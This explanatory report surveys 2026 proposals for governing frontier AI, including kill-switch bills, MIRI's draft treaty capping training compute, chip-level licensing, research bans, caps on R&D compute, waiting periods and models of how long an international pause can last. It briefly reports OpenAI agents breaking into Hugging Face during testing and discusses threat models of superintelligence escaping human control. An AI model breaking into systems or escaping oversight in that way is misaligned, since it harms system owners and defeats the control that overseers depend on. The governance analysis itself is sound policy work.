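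The department would then have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend the model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). These rules would have prevented the Commerce Department from stopping foreign access to Fable 5 with a letter. Under the Senate draft, by contrast, the government acts first and the company goes to court afterwards. If a case took a month, the Senate draft could keep a safe model off the market for that month, while Anthropic's proposal could leave a dangerous one in use.

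TechSpot joked that $999 million of damage and 49 deaths would apparently be acceptable. Any numerical limit could be mocked this way, and Anthropic's numbers closely follow those in California's law. The word "imminent" is a more serious problem. A model might teach somebody to make a virus months before an attack, and a judge might not consider that risk imminent until it was too late to withdraw the model's help. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a broader legislative plan.

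The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House in July, would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown in an emergency. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If the revenue test applies to each model separately, the law would not cover a new model at first, when people know least about it.

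A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day, which would add up to $500 million in 25 days. But the bill would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and systems the company does not offer to others. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January, when unfinished bills lapse.

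Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers transparency, outside audits and incident reports. As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own substantive duties in these areas. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a summary of a revised version that would keep state laws with stronger protections than the federal law, but the new text had not appeared a week later.

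Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and that Senator Josh Hawley had a separate safety bill, but that senators did not expect any of these bills to advance.

The Democrats won both chambers in November, so from January they will decide which bills come up. Giella (2026) reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* that Van Hollen, who is running for Senate majority leader, wants mandatory independent evaluations of leading AI companies. In a letter to the candidates, the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) also asks for outside evaluation. The office suggests that Congress consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves or their successors more capable. Such a ban would limit development regardless of how the models were used.

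## Proposals for a worldwide ceiling on training compute

A ban on large training runs in only one country would not work for long. If only the United States stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. If China also stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, published this draft treaty in November 2025 as an example of a ban that would cover all countries.

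MIRI's main worry is that superintelligence built with present methods would probably escape human control and kill everybody. It wants governments to halt AI progress until researchers know how to prevent that, which could take decades. A halt would also limit what AI can do for criminals and terrorists, which is a lesser concern for MIRI. MIRI accepts that governments do not yet have the political will for a treaty imposing one.

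### The MIRI draft

MIRI's draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. That is a tenth of the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and a hundredth of the threshold in California and New York. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, including the open-weight models DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120B. Companies could keep running those models, but nobody could use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. MIRI added this separate limit because nobody can recall an open-weight model, but retraining one at scale takes chips that inspectors can find.

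A developer planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit its code, training data and a compute estimate. Two on-site inspectors, one American and one Chinese, would both have to approve the run in writing and check that it used only methods from an approved list. They could ask for copies of the partly trained model and stop the run if it looked dangerous. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. A technical body could exempt safe uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above the ceiling.

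To enforce a ceiling, inspectors need to know where the chips are. The proposed treaty would give each country 120 days to put every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, but would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

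The draft lists how long a cluster of each size would need for a banned training run, assuming low-precision arithmetic and chips running at half their top speed. It also lists when authorities should have registered clusters of each size.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
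| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

The authorities would find clusters of 16 to 10,000 chips at about the time each could finish a banned training run, or slightly before. The largest sites are hard to hide, and intelligence agencies probably know about them already. To find smaller ones, the draft suggests checking sales records, interviewing technicians who install cooling systems, paying owners to hand over their chips, and running police stings on the black market. Smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. MIRI expects clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

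Inspectors at declared sites could replace the cables between chips with slow ones. With the methods of 2025, chips must exchange far more data during training than during inference, so a site with slow cables could run a chatbot but not train a large one. Inspectors could also repeat a sample of an operator's declared work to check that the chips had done it. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

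An Executive Council, made up at first of the United States and China, would run the treaty, and either could veto the council's decisions. The council could order a surprise inspection, and the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. But the council would have to agree unanimously, so either country could apparently block an inspection on its own soil. Both would also keep using their own spies and satellites.

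If a country broke the ban, the others would begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, even if it had never signed the treaty. Signatories would promise not to retaliate. MIRI spelled this out because it thinks a clear threat will deter cheating, though it is hard to imagine a nuclear-armed non-signatory accepting a strike on its territory. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and then surrender or disable its clusters.

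### Aguirre's limits on training and speed

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) proposes a much higher ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, more than anyone had used when he wrote in March 2025. He also proposes limiting inference to 10^20 operations a second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100s, so that an AI system cannot act too fast. MIRI would limit chip speed only where this helps inspectors tell training from inference.

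Under Aguirre's proposal, a model's total includes the compute that went into preparing its training data and into any larger model it was distilled from, so a company could not use distillation to get around the ceiling.

He would enforce both limits mostly through the chips. Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key for signing messages to a "governor", which by default would be the company that sold the chip. The governor would license a set amount of computation at a time, and the chip would stop if the governor did not renew the licence. Chips could also be restricted to connecting only with chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. To check a chip's location, the governor could time its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be less than 300 kilometres away.

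The licensing would apply to clusters of about 1,000 H100s or more. Aguirre says it would not require "intrusive, privacy-shattering surveillance", because a few companies make the hardware and they would need only a count of the operations, without access to anyone's data or models. He is probably right for a ceiling this high, since counting operations does not reveal what people ask a chatbot.

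MIRI trusts the hardware less than Aguirre, who thinks existing chips are good enough for a first version. Owners could decline to install chip-tracking software, and a government could probably break the security of today's chips. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that better mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, so it proposes starting with on-site inspectors. Both MIRI and Aguirre could be right, since security that a government can break may still stop most companies.

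The two plans would monitor very different numbers of people and machines.

| Who or what | MIRI's draft | Aguirre's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Fabrication, memory, testing, packaging, sale and installation | Must build in the meters and locks |
| Data centres | All clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Connected clusters of about 1,000 H100s or more |
| Training runs | Code, data and model copies, from 10^22 FLOP | Amount of compute, from 10^25 FLOP |
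| Running models | Enough to show that the chips are not training | Amount and speed of computation |
| AI researchers | Interviews and job changes, for thousands or tens of thousands of people | No monitoring |

Aguirre's plan is less intrusive partly because it is less ambitious. He concedes that a limit on compute is unlikely to prevent AI capable of serious harm unless the limit is quite low. The largest training runs had probably passed only 10^26 FLOP in 2025, so the models that alarmed governments in 2026 may well have been under his ceiling. He relies on other rules to cover such models, including strict liability for developers whose systems are all three of highly capable, general and autonomous. Under strict liability, a victim would not have to prove that the developer was careless.

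### How better methods erode the ceiling

MIRI's numbers give an idea of how quickly better training methods could weaken a ceiling. Under its draft, anyone could keep 16 H100s without supervision. If they run for a year at 40% of their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, they perform

$$16 \times (9.89 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.4 \times (3.15 \times 10^{7}) \approx 2 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

or a fifth of the ceiling. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* every year, such a run will match what 10^24 FLOP can do today after

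$$\frac{\ln 5}{\ln r} \text{ years}$$

The draft uses a 2024 estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, which gives about a year and a half. The more efficient arithmetic in MIRI's table would shorten that time, because the chips would start at half the ceiling.

The same calculation applies to a home computer. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer hardware. A graphics card with a fifth of an H100's speed would perform about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP in a year, which is 1/400 of the ceiling. If the compute required fell threefold each year, that gap would close in five and a half years.

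Most newer estimates of algorithmic progress are faster. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) identifies the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each of a series of capability levels with the least compute. The compute needed fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the levels were combined. The post predicts a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50. By contrast, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three estimates between threefold and fourfold.

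The estimates differ partly because the 2024 one covered only the main stage of training, while the faster ones also include later training, which has improved a great deal.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | 16 H100s match the ceiling after | One home card matches it after |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 18 months | 5.5 years |
| 10-fold | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 20-fold | 6 months | 2 years |

The times given for the home card are probably too short. A single card may not have enough memory for the model, and some new methods help much more in large training runs. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Much of the measured progress also comes from better data, including text written by stronger models. During a halt, existing models could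 still supply such text, but no stronger ones would appear.

Even so, the ceiling would have to keep falling to hold capability steady. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold each year, Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP would have to drop to MIRI's 10^24 in three years. He admits that a compute limit might not be useful for very long if leading models improve as quickly as image recognition did, where the compute needed fell 2.5-fold a year, but he thinks the extra time would still be worth having.

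MIRI proposes restricting research to stop AI methods from improving. If they kept improving, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. MIRI doubts that they could, and calls such monitoring "certainly not morally desirable" in any case.

### Restricting research

The draft would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on faster AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited research, but some of the rest could continue under supervision.

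If a ban on frontier AI research worked, the ceiling would last much longer. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses that criminalizing such research would reduce effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If effort fell to a tenth and progress, previously tenfold a year, slowed in proportion, 16 H100s would need seven years to match the ceiling instead of eight months, and a home graphics card would need 26 years.

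A single discovery could undo this. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another invention of that size would immediately put the 16 chips over the ceiling in effective compute, since they start at a fifth of it.

Such a discovery might not need many chips. Scher cites a study which found that developers had needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to work out about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The treaty would exempt clusters up to twice that size, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. However, many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones, so anyone who wanted to be sure that a method worked would eventually need a bigger and more visible cluster.

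Small experiments are easy to hide, so inspectors would have to watch people. The draft agreement estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are essential. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may have some basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number who matter.

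Scher lists 28 ways to check that these people and their employers are obeying the rules, and warns that some may be undesirable. Officials could interview researchers, put monitoring software on their work computers, read their papers before publication, and make them work in secure rooms without their phones. Intelligence agencies could intercept their messages, and police could search their property or invite them to join a fake secret project. Scher also includes lie detectors, while noting that scientists have not shown them to be reliable. Companies might also have to accept auditors on their premises.

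The researchers on the list are a much smaller group than the nearly one billion people who use AI, but monitoring them would be much more intrusive. A chatbot user gives up the privacy of some conversations, while a listed researcher might have to explain a change of job to both their own government and a foreign one.

Scher expects the less intrusive methods to be among the most useful. The best ways to discover a secret project are probably ordinary intelligence work and whistleblowers, whom governments could offer money and asylum. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. At known companies, software could review code and alert a person only when it found something suspicious. Governments could also offer incentives to comply. For example, from 1994 an international centre gave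 former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills.

The draft cites American restrictions on cryptography as a precedent for controlling research, but those restrictions stopped neither the Stanford talk nor Phil Zimmermann's encryption program, PGP. Strong encryption ran on any personal computer, however, while a frontier AI model still needs a data centre. Hiding one research result would therefore not be enough to exceed the ceiling while inspectors controlled the large clusters.

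### Stopping before dangerous models exist

These proposals depend on governments stopping training before anybody has a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, or that could do much of the work of AI research. MIRI calls this condition crucial. Once such a model exists, governments would also have to control inference, which MIRI says would be more invasive.

In August 2025 MIRI thought there was still time to cap training without monitoring how people used existing models. Those models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so inspectors would only have to check whether a data centre was training a new model.

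For hacking, that condition probably stopped being met with Mythos Preview in April 2026. No one is known to have caused a catastrophe with it, but the American government considered its successors dangerous enough to restrict. Open-weight models may have caught up with it by now, and a ban on new training would not take them away from people who had already downloaded them.

For AI research, the condition may not hold by the time a treaty is ready. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of the research by then, perhaps all of it. Until now, a secret project has needed both chips and rare human experts. If AI can replace the experts, such a project will need only chips and a copy of a capable model, and interviewing tens of thousands of people will be of little use.

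MIRI's numbers are also out of date. It chose 10^24 FLOP for the methods of mid-2025, when it considered DeepSeek-V3, at 3 × 10^24, to be close to the state of the art. If the compute needed has fallen at a tenfold yearly rate, then after sixteen months a run of 10^24 FLOP can do what took about

$$10^{24} \times 10^{16/12} \approx 2 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

at the time. To hold capability at the level MIRI intended, the ceiling would now have to be about 5 × 10^22, not far above the point where it wanted supervision to begin. The draft lets the treaty's director lower the limits at once in an emergency, but the council would have to confirm the change within thirty days.

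Controlling inference would mean reading what people type. Scher describes classifiers that would check every prompt, answer and use of a software tool for signs of forbidden research. Large AI companies already run similar classifiers, and adding AI research to the forbidden subjects would be fairly easy, but proving to foreign inspectors that the classifiers covered everything would be much harder. Inference also needs few chips, so the classifiers would have to run on nearly every cluster in the world, and users would try to disguise their requests.

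Another method is to let chips run only approved models. This would preserve users' privacy, but nobody can yet prove that a model is unable to do dangerous research. The nearest precedent, software meant to stop people from copying films and music, has a poor record.

A ceiling adopted now would therefore involve much of the monitoring it was meant to make unnecessary. It could still stop models from becoming more capable than today's, which might matter more than the loss of privacy. Scher also points out that closely monitoring AI systems that do AI research raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

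### Power over chips

Some critics think controls on this scale would be as dangerous as the AI risks they are meant to prevent. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj argues that whoever controlled the world's computing power could use it to create a permanent authoritarian society. That risk is greater while democracies are weakening, and the result might be worse than extinction because it could involve vast suffering. Any judgment of a slowdown therefore has to consider the risk it creates as well as the risk from AI it removes.

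MIRI concedes that a government could abuse its power to track chips and researchers, but thinks the present course is more dangerous. It argues that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. A halt would give the public time to decide who should have that power. MIRI adds that the United States already has extensive surveillance, export controls and secrecy laws, and that shared control and narrow legal powers could limit abuse.

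The reply is good if superintelligence is close. It is less convincing about safeguards, which the draft mentions without explaining how they would work. At first, only two governments would share control, and both would receive everything the inspectors learned. Other countries could join the council's discussions only by invitation, so a researcher in Canada or India would have little protection if the US and Chinese governments agreed on something.

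Critics and supporters also disagree about whether AI chips are easier to control than uranium. Aguirre thinks they are, because a chip, unlike uranium, can have a lock built into it. thedavidsj, who advised the US government on export controls for AI chips, thinks they are harder to control. In large quantities, uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, so a government can guard it without monitoring everyone who uses electricity. AI chips have countless uses. thedavidsj spent months looking for a technical way to block only the very dangerous uses while preserving other users' privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

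Both points are sound, because a lock can count operations but cannot detect their purpose. thedavidsj's objection seems overstated if inspectors only need to distinguish training from inference, which they can do by measuring the traffic between chips. It is much more persuasive if they must distinguish one kind of inference from another, as the models of 2026 have probably made necessary. thedavidsj still supports milder measures, including some export controls and identity checks on customers.

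### Lost capabilities

MIRI acknowledges that its treaty would mean giving up useful AI, ending America's lead in the technology, and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. People would keep the services they already have, and companies could still develop specialised AI for drug discovery, materials and climate modelling. Aguirre similarly expects most of the benefits to come from "Tool AI", systems that lack at least one of high autonomy, generality and superhuman intelligence.

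Anthropic's general models have already beaten specialised protein models at one of the tasks those models were built for. If such results are common, a halt to general AI would also slow medicine, even with an exemption for medical research. Economists have tried to estimate how much a delay would cost.

An alternative to a ceiling is to keep the benefits of more capable AI and build defences. MIRI argues that for some weapons, possibly including biological ones, attack may always take fewer resources than defence, and that even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may be ahead for a time. The slow repair of open-source software in 2026 supports the second point, although the repairs also depended on a more capable model finding the flaws.

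### The boundary of forbidden research

Another weakness of the research ban is that nobody has defined it precisely. It would cover work that would "materially advance toward ASI", meaning artificial superintelligence, and exclude applications that do not improve general ability. But a faster way to train a model of proteins may also be a faster way to train a chatbot. According to the draft agreement, even its definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining so that it does not apply to spellcheckers. Scher's paper deliberately leaves the ban's boundary for others to define.

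A division of the treaty's technical body would decide doubtful cases and could move the boundary as the field changed. American nuclear law offers a precedent. It treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen, and officials decide day to day what that covers. The courts have never settled whether the law is constitutional, because the government dropped the main test case in 1979. AI research is also a much larger and more commercial field than nuclear weapons research, and companies would constantly press for a lenient reading of the rules.

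Scher suggests that researchers at high-risk organisations register their plans in advance. They would then know whether their work was allowed, and could not easily claim to have broken the rules by mistake. Software might review the plans much faster than committees approve medical trials. But Scher also notes that it is hard to predict where research will lead, so cautious officials would block harmless projects, while lenient ones might approve an advance as significant as the transformer architecture.

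Inspectors could avoid some of these judgements by limiting how much computing power a laboratory may use for experiments, whatever the experiments are about.

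## Proposals to limit the computing power spent on AI research

In the second half of 2026, AI researchers and company leaders proposed several limits on the computing power that leading AI companies spend on AI research. The proposals are meant to slow the development of the most capable models, which supporters call "pacing the frontier". Most do not set a level of capability at which progress must stop.

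### Dangers before release

OpenAI was still testing an unreleased model when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A limit on releases would not have applied, and monitoring customers would have revealed nothing, because no customer was involved.

AI companies also use their models to develop better ones. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks AI can't yet do this without any human intervention but may be able to soon.

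On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development, but it did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

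A week later the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It proposed that each company use at least, say, 70% of its computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for everything else. With a few exceptions, the company would have to publish all the code and results of its safety research. Auditors would then not have to judge whether a project was really about safety, because a company gains little from a discovery it must share with its rivals.

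IFP, a think tank, prefers a conditional rule because more advanced AI could bring economic growth and new cures. Companies would carry on as usual until automated AI research passed a threshold of severe risk. The government would then encourage them to move computing power and staff into serving customers, building applications or making the research safer.

### Dean and Larsen's cap

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes a more detailed scheme. A company would log everything its chips do, and its staff and AI software would sort the log into capability research and other work. Capability research includes training stronger models, experimenting with methods and data, and using AI to help with either. A project that makes models both safer and more capable also counts as capability research.

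Dean and Larsen admit that many projects are hard to classify. They think the exact definition doesn't matter much, as long as a company can't use the computing power outside the cap to make its models much more capable.

The company would publish the share of computing power that went to each use, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe its methods, its likely errors, and a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it had not counted as capability research. An independent auditor would check the report. A cap on capability research would then move computing power to other uses, as an invented example in the proposal illustrates.

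| Use of computing power | Without a cap | With a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The figures for capability research include a small amount of work for customers that the company also uses to train its models.

Dean and Larsen estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year. They use this term for the rapid progress they expect once AI does most AI research. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose that a company's total computing power doubles every six months. If it cuts the research share from 66% to 15%, it will always have as much computing power for research as it would otherwise have had

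$$6 \times \log_2 \frac{66}{15} \approx 13 \text{ months}$$

earlier. The amount would still double every six months, so the cap would slow research without ever stopping it.

The cap would burden current users less than the other ceilings would. In the example, customers' share of the computing power rises from 19% to 51%, so a company could run its existing models about 2.7 times as much. A laboratory that uses one of those models to look for drugs might be able to use it more and at a lower price, but would wait longer for a better model.

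Dean and Larsen published their scheme quickly and are not very confident in any of its details. They also think a year's delay would probably not be enough to prevent AI from taking control. They want governments to use the year to arrange something more durable, such as MIRI's treaty banning large training runs.

### What the log records

The public would see only percentages, but the log behind them would be much more detailed.

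| Work | Who is in the log | What else is in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Research | The employee responsible | Code, datasets, and any AI agents that the job started or that started it |
| Serving customers | The customer's account or access key | Model, number of tokens, whether the work feeds into training, and the conversation itself |
| Use by the company's own staff | An access key | Model, number of tokens, any research jobs started, and the conversation itself |
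| Monitoring for misuse | The employee responsible | Model, number of tokens, the work under review, and the conversation itself |

The log would leave out conversations under zero data retention, which consumers cannot get.

Auditors enforcing a limit on research would have to examine data about people who do no AI research, because they could not tell from the research department's records alone whether the company had counted research as computing used to serve customers. Companies also train models on some customer conversations, so serving those customers is partly research.

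Large AI companies already keep much of this information to detect misuse. The scheme would give them another reason to keep it, and would also let an auditor check it. The scheme could cover hundreds of millions of people, as many as the companies' existing monitoring does. The auditor would look for hidden research rather than criminals, but a court or government could still demand the records for other purposes.

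The scheme might be almost as accurate if it stored text only for the largest accounts. In Dean and Larsen's invented sample log, one customer uses 0.4 GPU-hours (one AI chip working for 24 minutes) and one employee's research job uses 96,000, or 240,000 times as much. An auditor would learn very little about the company's research from the customer's conversation.

### Audits that reveal less

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says it is possible, or soon will be, to verify how much computing power a developer has and how it divides that power between training and inference. Human auditors could do this if the company gave them access and some trust. Another method is software that keeps records that are hard to falsify, possibly using cryptography.

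For example, a company could give the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of each log entry when it makes the entry. If anyone later changed the entry, the fingerprint would no longer match. The company would keep the entries themselves and show the auditor only a few, which the auditor would choose at random. If a tenth of the entries were false, and the auditor could recognise a false one, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 30 would be

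$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 0.96$$

The auditor could therefore detect a large deception without reading millions of entries. If only one entry in a hundred were false, the chance of detection would fall to 26%, so the auditor would have to read many more entries to find a small deception.

Fingerprints can't show that an entry was true when the company made it. Distinguishing training from inference isn't enough either, because AI research now involves a lot of inference. An inspector who measures only power and network traffic may struggle to tell a coding agent that improves a bank's website from one that improves a company's training software, so a person or a program has to look at what the agent is doing.

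A program inside the company could read each conversation and give the auditor only a label, such as "research" or "customer service". This would keep conversations private from the auditor but not from the company. The scheme already accepts customers with zero data retention, so account names and token counts may be enough for most other customers too. If they aren't, the exemption for zero-retention customers leaves a gap in the audit.

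Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak for a company with a strong incentive to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure to cheat. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company that reported using 15% for capability research might be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allowed. An audit this accurate could show whether a company had slowed down, but it could not enforce the cap precisely.

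Executives might also lie, or staff might deceive them. Dean and Larsen want misreporting to carry legal penalties. They suggest starting with the safety plans that companies publish under California's SB 53, and perhaps later including the figures in financial reports. They expect that many chief executives would check their companies more carefully if they could get into trouble for a false report.

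### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, and he expects the technology to bring great benefits, especially in medicine. But he thinks companies should slow down enough to develop it safely.

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the CEO's five-part plan for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. Each company would also admit embedded evaluators, who would have roughly the same access as employees. A speed limit would restrict the use of new models in AI research,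 and another rule would moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

The government could block both releases and internal training if they posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wants the government to follow a defined procedure that prevents "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", which is understandable after the letter that shut down Fable 5.

For the speed limit, he suggests that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future models. An agency could extend the wait. The wait covers only this use, so the company could still offer the model to customers. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days as an experiment, and has delayed training its next model from November to January.

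Gould and Bostock tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, 2026). A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. During the wait, researchers could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's delayed training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. Both sets of estimates come from the same group's modelling, so their agreement is weak evidence.

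Amodei wrote in his first essay on the subject, in September, that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His waiting period by itself would provide much less time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. Häggström, who wants to stop the car, had thought Amodei wanted to slow down to 50, but changed this to 85 after reading about the 14 days.

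In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider a cap on AI R&D compute about as good as a deployment lag, or slightly better. Ideally, they would have a company use both, because a cap works immediately and a lag has more lasting benefits.

Enforcing a wait requires much of the same monitoring as enforcing a cap. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could break almost any limit on research by using computing power that nobody was checking. To enforce the 60-day wait, the embedded evaluators would have to know what the company's staff were using the new model for. They would watch a few thousand employees most closely, but would also need a reliable account of the remaining computing power, most of which might be serving customers.

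OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a proposal on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's essay. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that they want the companies to share limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. The proposal resembles a cap that rises in steps.

### The charge of regulatory capture

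David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies use to keep out competitors. Sacks argues that large AI companies could afford the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that businesses building many small custom models could not.

The strength of this objection depends on which companies the law covers. A $10 million audit is trivial for a company with $50 billion in revenue but would ruin a startup with $5 million. Amodei's plan is for frontier companies, though, and a law could exempt small developers, as California's revenue test does. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones people can download and customise. Exempting small developers would answer Sacks's objection but leave that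 risk in place.

According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also wants to let states pass stricter laws in most areas and to keep companies liable for harm even if they follow the federal rules. A company that wanted regulation only to protect itself would probably ask for the opposite.

Sacks's objection may apply better to Dean and Larsen's cap. A new company developing its first model has no customers to serve, so nearly all its computing power goes to research, and it could hardly begin under a 15% cap. Established companies would keep their relative positions, since those with more computing power could still use more of it for research. Governments could avoid holding back new companies by applying the cap only above a certain amount of computing power.

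### How long a pause can last

American companies that slowed down might lose their lead over Chinese ones. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States can take that risk because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Lifland and colleagues add that Chinese companies would also slow down, because they would have weaker American models to copy or steal. But the lead would not last indefinitely, so a long pause would probably need an agreement with China that each country could check the other was keeping.

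In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models how long such an agreement could work. In his main example, two countries, one six months behind the other, agree to stop capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research. Both keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months.

If the weaker country secretly restarted its research on the first day of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the stronger country's frozen models. If it restarted after a year, it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because it would have more chips. The longer the pause lasted, the less time the stronger country would have to discover the cheating and respond, even though the gap between their models had not changed.

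Gan gives each outcome a value. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1.0, and successful cheating is worth 3.2. If the other country discovers the cheating in time, the result is an open race. Cheating does not pay if the probability *p* of discovery satisfies

$$1.0p + 3.2(1-p) \le 2.5, \quad \text{or} \quad p \ge 0.32$$

Inspectors discover cheating at random, at an average rate of *m* times a month. The chance that they do so within *w* months is $1 - e^{-mw}$, so *mw* must be at least 0.383 to deter cheating. Monitoring at this rate costs each country 27*m*. Neither will pay more than 1.5, which is what it gains from the agreement compared with a race, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27. The time available for discovery must therefore be at least

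$$w = \frac{0.383}{1.5/27} \approx 6.9 \text{ months}$$

The weaker country's catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth.

The table shows how the result changes when Gan alters one assumption at a time.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|
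| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The agreement never works |
| The stronger country takes two months to respond | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
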